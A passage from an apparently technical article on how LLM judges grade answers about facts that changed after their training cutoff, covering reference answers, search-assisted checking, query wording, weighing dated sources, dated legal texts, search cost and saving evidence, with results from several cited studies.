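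Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that the problem may be worse in stronger models. They base this on how GPT-5.2 answered questions, and did not test it as a judge. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from a passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible and contradicted its beliefs than if the passage agreed with them.

But the paper also cites GPT-5.2's results when it had to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its beliefs to 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted them. A model that follows a plausible passage even when told to ignore it seems likely to follow a plausible reference too, so this result is evidence against the warning.

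In the test by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-5 marked almost no answers wrong when they matched the reference. The difference in tasks may explain much of this. GPT-5 had to compare an answer with a short reference, while GPT-5.2 had to draw an answer from a whole passage and choose among four options. The implausible passages were also deliberately strange, including one that attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. The two models may have used different amounts of reasoning too, which made a large difference for the Qwen judges.

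Neither study gave both models the same test, so GPT-5.2 could still be worse than GPT-5 at following references. But the test with swapped references is better evidence of how a strong reasoning model behaves as a judge, because it measured grading directly.

### Writing references that a judge will follow

A current reference should probably include an explanation when it is likely to surprise the judge. For example, "Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025 to succeed Claude 3.7 Sonnet" shows that the older name was once right and why it no longer is. In experiments by Sun, Bai and Dredze, which did not test judges, models relied more on a surprising passage when it came with an explanation, and also when it was simply repeated.

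The prompt should also state that the reference decides the verdict. Asking the judge to check whether the reference is reliable could make it less accurate. Lai and Huang told models to check a passage's reliability before either answering from it or declining to answer. With true passages about later events, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.0% for GPT-5.1 and from 71.6% to 56.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

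Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it by submitting each reference as if it were an answer, then submitting the outdated answer to the same question. The judge should pass every reference and fail every outdated answer. If it fails some references, a simple program can pass answers that exactly match the reference and leave only the rest to the judge.

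## Letting the judge search

Someone has to write reference answers and keep them current, whereas a judge with a search tool can look facts up itself. Search helps models find obscure facts, as it did for GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus. But the judge still has to find the right page, recognize that it is newer than the others, and rely on that page over its own training.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) recorded a case where this went wrong. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of the payments company PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, two weeks after Luna's training cutoff. Luna ran one search, got 18 results and opened none of them. It replied that the claim was accurate and cited an outdated article on PayPal's website.

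Suppose that a judge like Luna has to grade the answer "PayPal's chief executive is Alex Chriss. He took over in 2023."

### Splitting the answer into claims

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave their judges a fact-checking tool that first breaks each answer into single claims. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, because a search for "he took over in 2023" would find nothing useful. That claim becomes "Alex Chriss took over as PayPal's chief executive in 2023", which stays true whoever runs the company now.

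A judge that checks a whole answer at once can miss an outdated line among true ones. Walters and colleagues gave models with search access short lists of facts, each with one outdated line. GLM-5.3-Flash failed to identify that line 2% of the time, while Qwen3-8B, a small model, failed 33% of the time. When the prompt asked only for sources, GPT-OSS-120B did not flag the outdated line in 29 of 44 lists.

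Splitting also can't catch unstated assumptions. An answer that suggests asking Alex Chriss to sign a pledge on PayPal's behalf assumes that he runs the company but never states it. *BlindToChange* measured this problem using deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026. With search and high reasoning effort, models were nearly always right when asked directly whether someone had died. When they instead had to recommend people for a future task for which the dead person had been an obvious choice, their accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points with the model providers' own search tools. For people who had left office, the median drop was 15 points. The models were writing recommendations rather than judging them, but a judge could easily overlook the same assumptions.

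### Deciding what to check

Checking every claim is slow, so a judge may look up only those about facts that could have changed. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) asked six open models to estimate how soon the answer to a question would change, using 12 categories from "within an hour" to "never". The best model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right category 52% of the time and came within one category 79% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the labels, which another language model wrote and which matched human judgments on only 76% of a sample.

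Even a good estimate of the chance that a fact has changed isn't enough to decide whether to search. At the earlier rate of one new chief executive every five years, the chance of a change at PayPal between Luna's cutoff and 8 August was about 9%. A judge that searched only when a change was likely wouldn't look up the claim.

The models in *BlindToChange* seem to have made this mistake with deaths, which are rarer than changes of office. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of the requests involving someone who had died. When it ran at least two searches, it avoided recommending the dead person 79% of the time. The paper suggests also considering how much the answer depends on the fact. Chriss's job is the main point of the PayPal answer, so it is worth searching for even at 9%.

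### Writing the query

Luna searched for "site:paypal.com Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership". The query limited the results to the company's website and included the name in doubt, so it favoured pages about Chriss. A query such as "PayPal chief executive August 2026" would probably have worked better. A search for Chriss's recent activities could also mislead, because it might return an interview from January, which would suggest that nothing had changed. *BlindToChange* found failures of this kind.

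A sensible query can miss the best page. Walters and colleagues ran one standard query for each of 223 recently changed facts. For 62 facts (28%), the top ten results did not include the page the researchers had chosen as proof of the current answer, although another result may have contained the same fact.

### Weighing the sources and their dates

Luna's mistake is understandable, because a company's website is normally a good source on who runs it. But an old article shows only who ran the company when the article was published, and an article announcing that Lores would take over on 1 March doesn't confirm that he did.

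Luna answered without opening a page 54% of the time when it used its own search tool. Walters and colleagues also ran seven model configurations on saved search results. Answers that relied only on the previews in the results list were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Weaker models opening fewer pages may explain some of that gap.

A separate experiment on 50 athletes who had changed clubs is more convincing. Gemma 4 31B accepted the old club 14 times when it had to search, and never when the researchers put the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved less, with its errors falling from 16 (out of 49) to 8.

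A model can also have the current text in its prompt and still choose the old answer. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HOH*, built questions from facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. They gave models one passage with the current answer and a second passage that was either outdated or merely on a similar subject:

| Model | Correct, similar passage | Correct, outdated passage | Wrong, similar passage | Wrong, outdated passage |
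|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 83% | 4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 68% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 56% | 4% | 22% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. The problem persisted even though the prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

Changing the order of the passages didn't reliably help either. Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time with the newer passage first and 75% with the older one first. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 42% and 70%.

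Filtering out old pages can remove current ones too. In the researchers' own search engine, an outdated document appeared in the top five results for 88% of questions. Ranking older documents lower cut this to 50%, but it also cut the share of questions with a current document in the top five from 87% to 70%.

These models date from 2024, and the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, so they resembled the current passages more closely than most old web pages would. But Walters and colleagues found a similar conflict in newer models. When Qwen3-8B wrongly named an athlete's old club, the new club ranked higher partway through the computation, before the old one overtook it in the final layers. The prompt in that test also stated the old club, much as a judge's prompt does when the answer being graded is out of date.

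### Reaching a verdict

A judge that finds the right page may still dismiss it as fiction, as Gemini 3 sometimes seemed ready to do. It can also reason correctly and then enter the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge checking a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found a sentence that contradicted the claim and correctly concluded that the claim was false, but entered "supported". An automatic check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

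In one test, a small Qwen model judged 293 claims from older fact-checking collections. When it searched small sets of relevant texts, 34 claims that should have received a definite verdict ended up as "not enough information". The model had all the necessary evidence for 33 of these, so more searching would not have fixed them. It abstained on 15 of the 33, and automatic checks overrode its verdict on the other 18.

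For the PayPal claim, the judge should give its verdict with the sentence that supports it and the date of the page that sentence came from. A person could then quickly spot a verdict of "correct" next to a sentence naming Lores.

### Judges with and without search

The best evidence that search reduces staleness errors also comes from Walters and colleagues. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including deaths, transfers between clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. Models checked both the current and outdated versions of each fact, so guessing would be right half the time. The models could also reply that they couldn't verify a claim, and the accuracy figures exclude those replies.

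| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Verdicts without search | Verdicts with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own search tool | 55.7% | 97.5% | 345 | 443 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, saved results | 54.6% | 89.6% | 337 | 432 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, saved results | 53.6% | 93.8% | 194 | 385 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, saved results | 51.0% | 93.1% | 251 | 423 |
| Gemma 4 31B, saved results | 45.7% | 77.2% | 258 | 351 |
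| Qwen3-8B, saved results | 58.4% | 85.4% | 221 | 355 |

Search made the models more accurate and let them judge more of the roughly 450 claims. The second column shows that models did little better than chance on these facts even though every prompt included the date.

The tests with saved results were easier than ordinary searching in one respect, because the model checked each outdated claim using the pages it had opened for the current version of the claim. This meant the outdated claim couldn't distort the query the way it did with Chriss. Luna's own search tool didn't have this advantage, yet gave the best result in the table.

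Search helps less when the judge probably knows the facts already. Findeis and colleagues asked judges to choose between two long factual answers, one of which contained errors the researchers had inserted. With a simple prompt, web search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81%. With a more detailed prompt that told the judge to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without search and 80% with it. The detailed prompt therefore achieved most of the gain without search, but it probably wouldn't do so for post-cutoff facts.

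Adding tools lowered accuracy on other kinds of task by up to about two points, partly because the judge sometimes checked facts when it should have preferred a safe refusal.

Developers can also use search results to reward models during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a 2025 method in which a judge compares a response with web search results and gives a low score if any part of the response contradicts them. If the results are out of date, this rule would penalise an up-to-date answer.

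### Finding the law in force on the right date

For legal questions, the newest source can be the wrong one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes. Of these, 115 depend on amendments made after the training cutoffs of the models that answered them. In one, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January of that year. The other 197 questions concern older cases, to which an earlier version of the law applies.

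The models answered without search, with web search, and with two methods that searched a collection of statutes. Both of these methods took the date of the case from the question and excluded every version of the law that was not in force on that date. One then picked the provisions most similar to the question, while the other had the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The table shows how often the legal conclusion was fully correct:

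| Questions | Model | No search | Web search | Dated law, by similarity | Dated law, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff amendment (115) | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Post-cutoff amendment (115) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| Older case, one provision (113) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Older case, one provision (113) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
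| Older case, one provision (113) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Older case, several provisions (84) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Older case, several provisions (84) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Older case, several provisions (84) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

Many of the questions are yes-or-no, so a model could answer correctly by luck. On the post-cutoff questions, ChatGPT-5.1's reasoning was never fully correct without search. It was fully correct 3% of the time with web search and 46–50% with the dated law.

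Web search also worked noticeably better for cases after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Prior and colleagues think this is because search engines favour current versions of statutes.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of retrieval. The prompt for the test without search included an instruction to rely only on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 post-cutoff questions. The dated methods also had unusually good conditions, since the questions included the date and the collection contained past versions of each law. Few judges of general knowledge have such a collection.

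The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to grade the answers and had a legal expert independently score 192 of them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.821 on post-cutoff questions and 0.751 overall. But the judge had a reference answer that legal experts had approved, so it didn't have to find the applicable law. The high agreement supports giving a judge a current reference, but doesn't show that a judge could have graded as well by searching.

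### When search is worth its cost

Letting a judge search repeatedly can require many more model calls. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with procedures that allowed follow-up searches. The longer procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy. In the small collections, the first search had already found nearly all the evidence, so little improvement was to be expected. With the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages, the accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and the longer procedures didn't recover the loss.

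That judge was small and the claims were old, so the result may not apply to stronger models checking recent facts. In *BlindToChange*, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the requests involving people who had died rose from 35.5% at low effort to 94.5% at high effort, where it typically ran 16 searches per request.

The value of searching to check a claim depends on how likely the judge is to be wrong without it. Suppose 100 answers each name the chief executive given in the judge's training data, and 9 of those names are out of date. If the judge catches 8 of them by searching, it prevents one error for every 12 or 13 answers it checks. It might have to check thousands of answers about national capitals to prevent one error.

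When an answer contradicts the judge's memory, at least one of them is wrong or out of date, so a search is much more likely to be useful. But a judge that searched only in those cases would never catch an outdated answer that matches its memory, such as the one about Chriss.

A simple lookup is sometimes enough. In Shah and colleagues' test on internet standards, a program with a complete register could identify all 48 outdated citations without a language model. A table of current office-holders would work the same way if someone kept it complete.

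Search is least reliable in the first hours after an event, when most of the pages it finds are older than the event. Ouyang and colleagues found that models gave more wrong answers when they had only outdated passages than when they had no relevant passages. An early search could therefore make a judge more confident in the old answer. The few new pages may also all repeat one unconfirmed report. Answering "cannot verify" and trying again a day or two later would be safer.

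### Saving the evidence

Search makes verdicts harder to reproduce. If a judge grades one system on Monday and another on Friday, it may see different pages, and the second system could score higher just because a useful article came out on Wednesday. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, has all models use the same search engine because scores depend heavily on the search tool. But that engine's results can change from day to day. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) notes the same problem with grading criteria for answers that draw on the web.

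One remedy is to search once and save the evidence. The saved file should contain the queries, the time of the search, the results in order, and the full text and date of each page. Other judges can then grade from the same file. Walters and colleagues did much the same when they gave every model the same ten results for each fact, although they saved the text of only about four of the ten pages. *EAVer* (2026), which trains models to check long answers by searching, used a fixed local collection during training to avoid changes in outside search results.

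A judge may give different verdicts on the same saved evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues sent 293 identical requests to the same judge twice, with settings meant to remove randomness, and 20 verdicts changed. In other repeat runs every reply was the same, and they couldn't establish why. It therefore makes sense to save the verdicts too, and to run the judge several times on the same evidence to see how much its verdicts vary.

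The evidence also goes out of date. A file saved in January 2026 would still support the claim that Chriss runs PayPal even if a judge read it in August. Each file should include the date for which its evidence holds, and a question about the present needs a new search once the file is too old.

A missing page is harder to notice than an old one. Judges that use the same file are all missing the same information, so a second search with different wording is a better check than another judge.
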